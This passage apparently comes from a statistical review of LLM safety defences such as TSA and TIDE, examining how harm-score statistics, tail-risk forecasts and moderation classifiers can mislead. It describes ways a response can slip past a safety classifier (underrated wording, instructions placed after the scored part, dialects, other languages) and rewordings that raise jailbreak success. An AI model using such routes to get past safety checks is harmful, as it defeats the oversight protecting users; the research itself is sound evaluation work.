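The mean is the only one of the three that reflects both how many responses are bad and how high they score, but it combines the two in one figure. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a low mean can coexist with frequent failures. For any mean μ and any higher threshold τ, a share α of cases can exceed τ as long as α × τ is less than μ. In their construction, that share scores just above τ and all the other cases score zero. For GPT-OSS on HarmBench, the undefended mean was 0.046, so almost 9% of the prompts could have scored above 0.5. It is also possible that only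 one did, the prompt with the maximum score of 0.947.

### How the choice of statistic changes the rankings

This table ranks the five undefended models on HarmBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5, using the TSA results. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | By mean | By median | By maximum | By flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 1= | 5 | 3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1= |
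| Qwen3 14B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1= |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-OSS has the lowest mean (0.046) but also the highest maximum (0.947). Qwen3's mean is slightly higher, at 0.053, but its maximum is only 0.448, so a developer who cares more about the worst response than the average one would choose Qwen3.

Little data supports either preference. The difference in means adds up to about 3 points over 400 prompts, so three or four harmful responses could account for it. The difference in maxima depends on a single prompt for each model. On WildJailbreak, which has five times as many prompts, GPT-OSS was best on all four measures.

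The mean and the maximum differ more clearly for the defences tested on Llama. On WildJailbreak, SmoothLLM lowered the mean by 36% and AdaSteer by 46%, but their maxima were 0.954 and 0.947, compared with 0.951 for the undefended model. Both defences therefore made the responses to many prompts less harmful, but at least one response was still about as harmful as the undefended model's worst. Someone who saw only the maxima would conclude that the defences had no effect.

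The median is the most misleading of the three for comparing defences. RESTA halved Llama's median on WildJailbreak, from 0.020 to 0.010, but removed only 19 of the 218 flags. On HarmBench, SmoothLLM and TSA both reached a median of 0.001, although SmoothLLM still had 13 flagged prompts and TSA had none. A lower median mostly means that harmless responses received even lower scores, which does little for safety.

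TIDE's average maximum can be misleading too. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE and one setting of RAD had almost the same average maximum (0.156 and 0.159), but RAD left about 79 prompts with a toxic continuation and TIDE left about four. DeStein's average maximum was lower, at 0.116, yet it still left about 74. Its average is lower because it reduced scores on the other prompts further, to about 0.09 or less on average, compared with about 0.15 for TIDE. The 0.5 cut-off favours TIDE, but a gap of 70 or more prompts is too large to dismiss.

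Different statistics sometimes rank models differently. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to rate eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. It combined the ratings into one risk score per prompt and compared each model's mean score with its average on its worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 versus 0.463) but a higher average on the worst 5% (3.78 versus 3.50).

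In Abhishek and colleagues' table, ranking the models by the worst 5% instead of the mean swaps only two neighbours. This doesn't support their conclusion that worst-case harm is largely invisible in means. The worst 5% covers about 45 prompts here, so it is much steadier than a maximum. This may be one reason the two rankings agree better than they do in the TSA results.

### Are the reported medians consistent?

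Saglam and Kalogerias report that TSA optimised 218 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts for Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the medians. If TSA left the other 1,782 prompts unchanged, their scores should have stayed about the same, yet the median fell from 0.020 to 0.002.

The median could not have fallen below about the 39th percentile of the original scores, because TSA optimised only 218 of the 2,000 prompts. Those prompts started near the top, since each had a response that scored at least 0.1. If TSA had moved all of them to the bottom, the new median would be the score of a prompt that originally had about 782 others below it (1,000 − 218).

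For the new median to be 0.002, at least 782 of the unoptimised prompts must have scored 0.002 or less from the start. Because the old median was 0.020, at least 782 others must have scored 0.020 or more. Therefore, no more than 218 prompts scored between the two values, even though that range is supposed to be the middle of the distribution.

The means make this even less likely. Llama's mean fell from 0.106 to 0.012, so the total score fell from about 212 to about 24. If 218 prompts accounted for the whole fall, each dropped by 0.86 on average, and nearly all of them must have started close to the maximum of 0.951. The unoptimised prompts that scored 0.020 or more could then total at most about 24, an average of no more than about 0.03. The original scores would form three separate clusters, at 0.002 or below, at 0.02 to 0.03, and at around 0.9. A model that either refuses or complies could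 well have a gap between low and high scores, but a second gap among the harmless responses, exactly at the median, would be a strange coincidence.

A simpler explanation is that more than 218 prompts entered the loop, which the match with the number of flagged prompts already suggested. If 600 had entered, for example, the median could have fallen as far as the old 20th percentile.

A change between the two runs, such as an update to the moderation classifier or a difference in how the program formatted the prompts, could also have shifted every score. Or the code may have changed every prompt once before checking its score, as TIDE's pseudocode does. TSA would then have altered harmless prompts too, contrary to its description. Random sampling alone is a poor explanation because at temperature 0.1 it should raise about as many scores as it lowers.

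The tenfold fall in the median needs an explanation before anyone uses it as evidence of what TSA does to a typical prompt. A list of each prompt's scores before and after TSA, noting whether the prompt entered the loop, would be enough to explain it. This does not cast doubt on the fall in flagged prompts.

### What else should researchers report?

Three further statistics would fill most of the gap between the mean and the maximum:

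- An upper percentile is the score that a given share of prompts stay below, such as the 95th or 99th percentile.
- An exceedance rate is the share of prompts that score above a fixed threshold.
- The mean of the worst 1% is the average score of the highest-scoring 1% of prompts. Risk analysts call this kind of average conditional value at risk.

Two invented defences, each tested on 2,000 prompts, illustrate how the mean, median and maximum differ. With defence A, 20 prompts score 0.95 and the rest score 0.010. With defence B, one prompt scores 0.95, 19 score 0.15 and the rest score about 0.018.

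| Statistic | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Median | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Share of prompts above 0.5 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The mean and the maximum are the same for both, and the median is slightly better for A, even though A fails on 20 times as many prompts. The 95th percentile is also better for A because A fails on only 1% of prompts. A percentile doesn't show how bad the scores above it are, so researchers should report several, including at least one very high one.

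The exceedance rate is the easiest of the three to interpret, and its threshold would be public, unlike those behind the count of flagged prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab use this measure in their fine-tuning method, which aims for fewer than 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than a set amount. TSA stops optimising at 0.1, so the share of prompts above 0.1 will be close to zero whenever the optimisation succeeds. Rates at 0.05 and 0.5 would be more informative.

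The mean of the worst 1% would cover 20 prompts on WildJailbreak but only four on HarmBench, so the worst 5% would be a better choice there. The WildJailbreak mean would be especially useful for Gemma, because the published figures don't show whether most of the 59 prompts still flagged after TSA had scores close to the maximum of 0.844 or only slightly above 0.1.

Researchers can also report what the failures are like, separately from how often they occur. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's newer training method made the remaining failures less severe, which a count of failures alone would not show.

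All of these figures should come with the number of completions per prompt and a margin of error. Abhishek and colleagues estimated the margin by repeatedly resampling their prompts, a technique called bootstrapping. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them individually, because some of the models with similar averages on the worst 5% were statistically indistinguishable.

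## What does the spread of maxima say about tail risk?

Tail risk is the probability and severity of rare, very harmful outputs. The maximum harm scores in the TSA tests are an unreliable measure of it because they depend heavily on when TSA stops and on how many prompts each benchmark contains.

Without a defence, the five models' maxima on the two harmful sets range from 0.448 to 0.951. With TSA, the maxima for GPT-OSS, Qwen3, Llama and Phi all lie between 0.096 and 0.100 on both the harmful and benign prompts, but Gemma's are 0.844 on WildJailbreak, 0.623 on HarmBench and 0.199 on the benign prompts.

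### Why four models' maxima are nearly identical

TSA accepts a response as soon as it scores below 0.1, so a prompt can finish at 0.1 or more only if TSA fails on it. (Two of the maxima appear as 0.100, presumably because of rounding.) There will nearly always be some prompts that finish just under 0.1, either because TSA stopped there or because their original response already scored 0.09 or so. If just 30 scores fell at random between 0 and 0.1, the highest would average about 0.097. A developer who deleted every undefended response scoring 0.1 or more would get a similar maximum from the rest.

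The narrow band therefore shows that TSA succeeded on every tested prompt with these four models. Because there were no failures, it doesn't show how harmful a response would be if TSA failed. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, the maxima would probably have been just under 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias varied the threshold for Llama and Gemma but plotted only the mean scores and the number of rounds, so their results don't show this directly.

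The band also suggests that the reported scores belong to the same responses that ended the optimisation loop. If the scores had come from new completions generated afterwards, some prompts that had stopped just under 0.1 would probably have scored just above it, but none did. This is only a plausible reading, because at a temperature of 0.1 a new completion is often identical to the old one.

The difference matters in practice because TSA's pseudocode returns a matrix instead of a response. A system could give the user the response that the classifier has already scored below 0.1, or it could use the matrix to generate a new response that the classifier has not checked.

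### What would a failure look like?

Gemma, which probably has the least safety training of the five, is the only model with failures to examine. On WildJailbreak, TSA more than halved Gemma's mean score, from 0.137 to 0.065, but lowered its maximum only from 0.946 to 0.844. The worst prompt's three completions must each have scored at least 0.53 to average 0.844, so the failure was consistent across samples. On HarmBench, the mean fell by 39% and the maximum by 26%.

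When TSA fails on a prompt, the final score is no longer capped at 0.1. But TSA scores the original matrix first and returns the best matrix it has scored, so the final score should be no higher than the starting score, apart from random variation between responses. If TSA failed in real use on a prompt like Llama's worst on WildJailbreak, the score could be anywhere from 0.1 to about 0.95. The undefended maximum is therefore a better guide to how bad a failure could be than the 0.098 measured with TSA.

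### Maxima and sample size

Just as more completions tend to include a higher score, a larger set of prompts is more likely to include a rare one with a very high score. Maxima from sets of 210, 400 and 2,000 prompts are therefore not directly comparable. If a share p of all prompts score above some level, the chance that a sample of n prompts includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.2% of prompts score above 0.8, the chance of seeing at least one such prompt is 34% with 210 prompts, 55% with 400 and 98% with 2,000. The same model would therefore probably have a maximum below 0.8 on the smallest set and almost certainly above 0.8 on the largest.

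The undefended results fit this pattern. The five models' maxima lie between 0.849 and 0.951 on WildJailbreak, but range from 0.448 to 0.947 on HarmBench. Every model had at least one very high score on WildJailbreak's 2,000 prompts, while on HarmBench's 400, whether a model had one depended partly on chance. Qwen3's maximum was 0.448 on HarmBench and 0.944 on WildJailbreak, but we can't tell how much of this gap comes from the disguised requests and how much from having five times as many prompts. GPT-OSS is the exception, as its maximum was higher on the smaller set, which sample size cannot explain.

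A fairer comparison would average the maximum scores from many random draws of 400 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Each draw would have a 20% chance of including the worst prompt. This calculation requires the score of every prompt, not just the summary statistics.

### What can zero flags rule out?

The count of flagged prompts supports a more precise statement than the maximum does. If the true share of prompts that lead to a flag is p, the chance of seeing no flags among n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

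(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one flag more than 95% of the time.

| Prompts with no flags | 95% upper bound on the flag rate | Flags per million similar prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 210 (benign) | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 2,000 (WildJailbreak, harmful) | 0.15% | 1,500 |

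Given these bounds, the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. On WildJailbreak, the classifier flagged undefended Llama on 10.9% of prompts, so a rate of at most 0.15% is a reduction of about 70-fold or more. GPT-OSS started at 0.85%, so zero flagged prompts establishes only a more than fivefold reduction. On HarmBench, Qwen3 and Phi started at 2%, so the bound is consistent with a less than threefold reduction. Gemma still had 59 flagged prompts on WildJailbreak, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 2.3% to 3.8%.

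Pooling the four successful models would not tighten the bound for any one of them, because they all received the same prompts. To show that its flag rate is below 1 in 10,000, TSA would need about 30,000 prompts without a flag, and for 1 in a million it would need about 3 million. If none of the adversarial harmful prompts in the full WildJailbreak collection led to a flag, the bound would be about 1 in 28,000.

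The calculation assumes that the tested prompts are independent draws from the same source as the prompts users will later send. WildJailbreak's rewriters drew on a shared stock of tactics, so its prompts are not fully independent. If they came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, 2,000 prompts would carry as much information as 200, and the bound would be 1.5%. People trying to defeat TSA would also choose their prompts deliberately, and the bound does not apply to prompts unlike those in the test.

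Tuning is a smaller concern. Saglam and Kalogerias may have taken their 75 tuning prompts from the test set, but excluding those prompts would raise the WildJailbreak bound only from 0.150% to 0.156%.

### What happens when the model answers the same prompt many times?

A language model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The TSA tests sample only three completions per prompt, so they would usually miss a rare harmful response. Even if all three completions for a prompt are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a harmful one is still 63%. The low temperature narrows the range of responses further, so the tests mostly show each model's most likely answer.

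Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much checking only one response per prompt can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each prompt, each model gave one greedy response, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0.

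A small language model, fine-tuned as a judge, rated how much each response would help someone with bad intentions. Its ratings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. One response with a rating of 0.75 warned that making a fake ID is illegal and then began a list of general steps.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
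|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the TSA models, the number of prompts with a harmful response rose from 5 to about 230 with more sampling. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5 did, but after 1,000 samples per prompt it had done so for more.

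Judging errors could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly marked just 1 harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of prompts with 10,000 harmless responses would appear to have failed. But Olmo's figure of 17.9% comes from the same judge, which suggests that it wrongly marks no more than about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. Unless Llama's responses are much harder to judge, random errors would explain only a small part of its 74.0%.

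How quickly harmful responses accumulate depends on how the risk is distributed among prompts. Imagine two models that each give a harmful response 1% of the time. With the first model, every prompt has a 1% chance of producing one. With the second, 1% of prompts always produce one and the rest never do. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish the models. After 100 responses per prompt, about 63% of the first model's prompts have produced a harmful response at least once, compared with 1% of the second's.

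Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting rule. They assume that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of prompts that have not failed after N samples is then approximately

(share that have not failed after n samples) × (n/N)^α

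where α describes how many prompts have failure probabilities near zero. The more there are, the smaller α is, and the more slowly failures accumulate. Suppose that α is 0.4 and that 80% of prompts have not failed after 100 samples. After 1,000 samples, the rule predicts that about 32% still won't have failed. In tests on jailbreak attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt to predict the failure rate at 1,000, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. A simple baseline was off by 12. The rule can't be applied reliably to the TSA results, because three near-identical completions per prompt are too few to estimate α.

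How much repeated sampling matters for TSA depends on which response the user receives. If users always receive the response that the classifier checked, asking again produces a high-scoring response only when the loop fails. If the system generates a new response from the returned matrix, the chance of harm in each new response could add up, as it did in Angell and colleagues' experiment. TSA may well lower that chance, but the published tests don't measure it.

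### Estimating rare events with importance sampling

Taking 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, and even that many can't measure a probability far below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They take responses from an altered model that produces harmful text more often, then correct for the alteration. With k responses, the estimate is

probability of harm ≈ (1/k) × the sum over all k responses of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

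Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces response x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model produces it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. A harmful response therefore gets very little weight if the altered model is far more likely to produce it than the original model is.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one, while the same number from the altered model would include about 250. In the simplest case, each harmful response from the altered model has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. In practice, every response has its own weight because the two models differ more on some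 texts than on others.

The altered model must resemble the original, or a few responses with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues create the altered model by partly removing the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal. They can then bring it closer to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens, which can be enough because the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. They use a tenth of the prompts to find the combination that gives the steadiest estimates.

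The results matched those of direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This made it practical to study small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 prompts. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. In a direct check on 100 prompts, with 100 responses each, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original prompts and 61% of their worst rewordings.

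This is another reason to be careful with the bounds from zero flags. A prompt that TSA handled successfully may have a close paraphrase with much higher risk, and the benchmark might not include it.

### From tested prompts to unseen ones

With a risk estimate for each tested prompt, one can forecast the worst case among new prompts from the same source. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose chance of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is about

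1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of the tested prompts have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one like that. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by randomly putting 30% of their 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and treating the other 70% as new. The forecasts were close to the actual results.

The test was easier than real deployment, however, because the prompts were split by rewording rather than by question. Nearly every question would have had at least one of its 25 rewordings in the evaluation set, so the "unseen" prompts were new phrasings of questions that the forecast already covered. The formula also forecasts zero risk for any τ above the highest risk in the evaluation set, however many new prompts there are, because F(τ) is 1 there.

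### Extreme value forecasts

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate further. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a sample of independent values approaches one of three known families as the sample grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that language-model risks belong to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on a suitable scale.

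They start with each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The conversion spreads out probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer prompts. In an invented example, the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

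| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest prompt | Its probability of a harmful response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

Even the riskiest prompt in the measured sample usually gets a safe response, but the forecast shows that a large deployment would include prompts that often get harmful ones.

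To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

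Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were more accurate in this experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

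They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across the whole deployment when the model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even when the maximum risk across prompts is low, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. They warn that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to chance, and that a small evaluation set may not reach the part of the tail where the line fits.

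Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that these problems can be serious with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the highest score among 2,050 new prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

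They trace the errors to three causes. Ten or so points determine a line only roughly, and on average this makes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also curve, which can push the forecast either way. The evaluation set may also lack a rare kind of prompt that turns up in deployment, which would make the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a dangerous request. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but a deployment with 10 billion would include about 100. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, fitting the line better won't correct this error.

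Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the WildChat prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. TSA doesn't change the model's weights, so it could not use this training directly, but a developer could train the model this way before adding TSA.

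### What would a tail-risk test of TSA need?

An extreme value forecast from TSA's reported harm scores would be meaningless. When TSA succeeds on every prompt, the ten highest scores all fall just under 0.1, and extending a line through them would give a maximum only slightly higher for a million prompts. Any prompt on which TSA failed would be the rare kind that Schwarzer and Niekum describe, absent from the evaluation set, and its score would be far above the line. The forecast needs a quantity that the stopping rule doesn't cap, such as each prompt's probability of producing a harmful final response.

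A useful test would have these parts:

1. Researchers would choose a large source of prompts, describe it fully and keep it separate from the prompts used for tuning. Rewordings of the same request would stay together, all in the evaluation set or all in the deployment set.
2. They would decide whether the user receives the checked response or a new one generated from the returned matrix, and measure that response.
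3. For each prompt, they would run the whole procedure many times at the temperature that users would have. TSA's probes are random, so a prompt that succeeds in one run may fail in another.
4. They would forecast the highest failure probability from a small part of the data, then check the forecast on a part at least ten times as large.
5. They would do the same for the undefended model, to see whether TSA reduces the rare failures as much as the common ones.

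With 100 runs for each of 2,000 prompts, the third step would take 200,000 runs, each producing at least one response. Importance sampling could reduce the number of responses needed once TSA has returned a matrix. Researchers could keep that matrix fixed, sample from an altered version of the model, and reweight the responses as Angell and colleagues do. This method requires access to the model's weights, and it would not account for the randomness of the search itself, because the probability of a response across all possible searches has no simple formula.

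A method that needs only prompts and responses could treat TSA and the model as one system. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough responses pass the target level, then multiply the shares that passed each level. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first level, a tenth of their variations pass the second and 30% of the next variations reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

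Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 responses per estimate, but they measured overlong and repetitive output, not harmful content. They built their prompts from tokens close to random points in another model's embedding space, so the prompts are unlike anything a user would write. The estimates varied substantially with which model they used for this, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates for real deployments. For TSA, the prompt variations would have to be realistic requests. The harm score would also have to vary enough between prompts to guide the search, which is difficult when TSA pushes nearly every score below 0.1. Counting the rounds TSA needs to succeed might work better, since a prompt that takes nine rounds is closer to failure than one that takes one.

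## Does a lower harm score mean less harm?

In TSA, the moderation classifier both guides the search and scores the result. A lower score can mean that the response has become safer, or that it has become a kind of text whose harm the classifier underestimates. Suppose that, for the earlier request for help getting into someone else's locked car, one step lowers the harm score from 0.62 to 0.05. Four quite different responses could have a score of 0.05.

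| New response | Less harmful? | Any help to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Yes | No |
| Advice to call the owner or a locksmith | Yes | Yes |
| The same instructions, in wording that the classifier underrates | No | Yes |
| A long introduction, with the instructions after the part that the classifier sees | No | Yes |

The TSA results consist of scores and flags, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

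### Over-optimising a proxy

The harm score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for harm itself. Write it as

s = h + e

where h is the response's true harm and e is the classifier's error. A search for the lowest s favours harmless responses, but it also favours responses whose harm the classifier underestimates. If h and e vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of the fall in s that comes from a real fall in harm is, on average,

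σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_e²)

where σ_h and σ_e are the standard deviations of h and e. If the error varies half as much as the harm, 80% of the improvement is real. If they vary equally, only 50% is.

In this simple case, a harder search still reduces harm, though by less than the score suggests. But a classifier can also rate some kinds of text as harmless whatever they contain, and a harder search is more likely to find such text. Past some point, the score may keep improving while the text gets worse, as happened in Lin and Zhang's best-of-N test.

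TSA searches much less hard than that. It never returns a probe, so when the first step fixes a prompt, as it usually does with Llama, TSA has chosen between only two candidates. Its estimated direction is also too inaccurate to target the classifier's errors, so it would reach a blind spot mostly by luck. TSA also stops at a score of 0.1 instead of continuing to the lowest score it can find. Saglam and Kalogerias gave TIDE a stopping threshold partly to prevent over-optimisation. Gemma's prompts are more exposed to over-optimisation than the other models' prompts because they go through about six rounds.

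All this makes it unlikely that TSA systematically exploits the classifier. It offers no protection against the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

### TIDE's check with a second scorer

Saglam and Kalogerias tested whether TIDE's improvement depended on the scorer. Perspective API still guided the search, but they rescored the finished continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. They compared TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in fluency. The figures are average maximum toxicity on the challenging fragments.

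| Model | TIDE | RAD | TIDE lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.123 | 0.127 | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.091 | 0.237 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.112 | 0.145 | 23% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.114 | 0.121 | 6% |

Saglam and Kalogerias report that the undefended models score about the same with Detoxify as with Perspective. GPT-2's average maximum toxicity score with Perspective was 0.591. A fall from roughly that level to 0.114 is good evidence that TIDE removes toxic language and doesn't just exploit Perspective's errors.

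The check gives weaker support to the claim that TIDE beats RAD. On GPT-2, TIDE's average maximum was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective, but only 6% lower according to Detoxify. This could mean that part of TIDE's advantage came from fitting Perspective in particular, although the two scales may also differ. The gap on Llama is too small to mean much without a margin of error. The gap on Qwen3 is large partly because TIDE did not reduce that model's fluency, so the matching version of RAD was very weak.

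Detoxify is also not fully independent of Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, ran the three competitions that supplied Detoxify's training data. They also review evidence that Perspective misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge and gives high scores to harmless text in African-American English. TIDE could therefore lower a score by steering a continuation away from a dialect, and a second scorer with the same bias would also show an improvement.

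Saglam and Kalogerias report no check with a second scorer for TSA.

### How often is the moderation classifier wrong?

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested OpenAI's current moderation model and 22 other systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells such systems. OpenAI's model caught 69.9% of the harmful responses, which put it 22nd out of 23, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The best system caught 96.1% of the harmful responses. When tested on users' requests instead, OpenAI's model caught 74.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones.

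Some of these misses involve harms that OpenAI's 13 categories don't clearly cover, such as invasion of privacy and psychological manipulation. OpenAI may not regard these misses as errors, but TSA can't reduce harms that its scorer doesn't measure.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. *GLiGuard* (2026), an analysis of a different classifier, attributes a meaningful share of apparent errors to debatable labels. For example, one dataset labelled a question about how to avoid illegal gambling as unsafe. Waibl and colleagues checked only 200 of their 1,000 harmful responses by hand. But five systems agreed with more than 94% of the labels, so wrong labels can account for only a small part of a 30% miss rate.

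If the same error rates applied to Llama's undefended responses on WildJailbreak, where 218 prompts were flagged, about 295 prompts would have harmful responses, and about 90 of those would be unflagged. TSA would not change any of the unflagged harmful responses that scored below 0.1.

The error rates also suggest how many harmful responses TSA might accept during the search. A classifier that catches 70% of harmful responses misses about three for every seven it catches. Qwen3's prompts on WildJailbreak needed 2.1 steps on average, so each produced about 1.1 new responses that the classifier rejected before one that it accepted. If the rejected ones were all harmful, the expected number of harmful responses that it missed is

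1.1 × 3/7 ≈ 0.47 per prompt

TSA stops at the first response that scores below 0.1, so up to 47% of the final responses for these prompts could be harmful. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 34% for Phi, 9% for GPT-OSS and almost 0% for Llama.

These estimates are probably too high. A new response to the same prompt is likely to resemble one that the classifier has already caught. The miss rate also presumably depends on OpenAI's flags, and a threshold of 0.1 is probably stricter than those. The comparison between models is more informative. With Llama, the classifier accepted nearly every response after the first step. If many of those responses had still been harmful, it should have rejected most of them, and the average number of steps would have been well above one. Llama's result is therefore more convincing than Qwen3's or Phi's, even though all three ended with no flags.

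The low false-alarm rate is weak evidence about refusals, because the harmless responses in the test answer harmless requests. *RealHarm* (2025) has a more relevant set, which pairs problematic requests with safe replies.

Error rates also vary between kinds of content. For images, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's classifier was correct for 93.3% of the images it flagged for self-harm but caught only 14.9% of all self-harm images. A randomly chosen self-harm image still had about a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen image without self-harm, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Text may be different, but this is a reason to prefer a low threshold such as TSA's to the classifier's own flags.

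Harm scores also depend on language. OpenAI reports that its newer model works better across languages, but according to *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), OpenAI has not specifically tested or adapted it for Moroccan Arabic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while it scored the same insult in English at 0.97. The TSA benchmarks are in English, so a score below 0.1 in another language may not offer the same protection.

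Even a classifier that sorted every text correctly would not measure how useful a response is to a wrongdoer. It would put working instructions for making a poison in the same category as instructions that would fail, and Waibl and colleagues did not check whether their harmful responses were factually correct. Angell and colleagues' judge came closer to measuring practical danger because it rated how much each response would help someone with bad intentions. TSA could make a response less useful to a criminal without lowering its harm score, or lower the score by removing alarming words while leaving the method intact.

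Rescoring the TSA responses with another classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, would cost less than one dollar in computing time at the batch cost that Waibl and colleagues measured. That classifier caught 95.8% of harmful responses with no false alarms. The estimate covers about 78,000 responses, because five models each produced three completions for each of 2,610 prompts, both with and without TSA.

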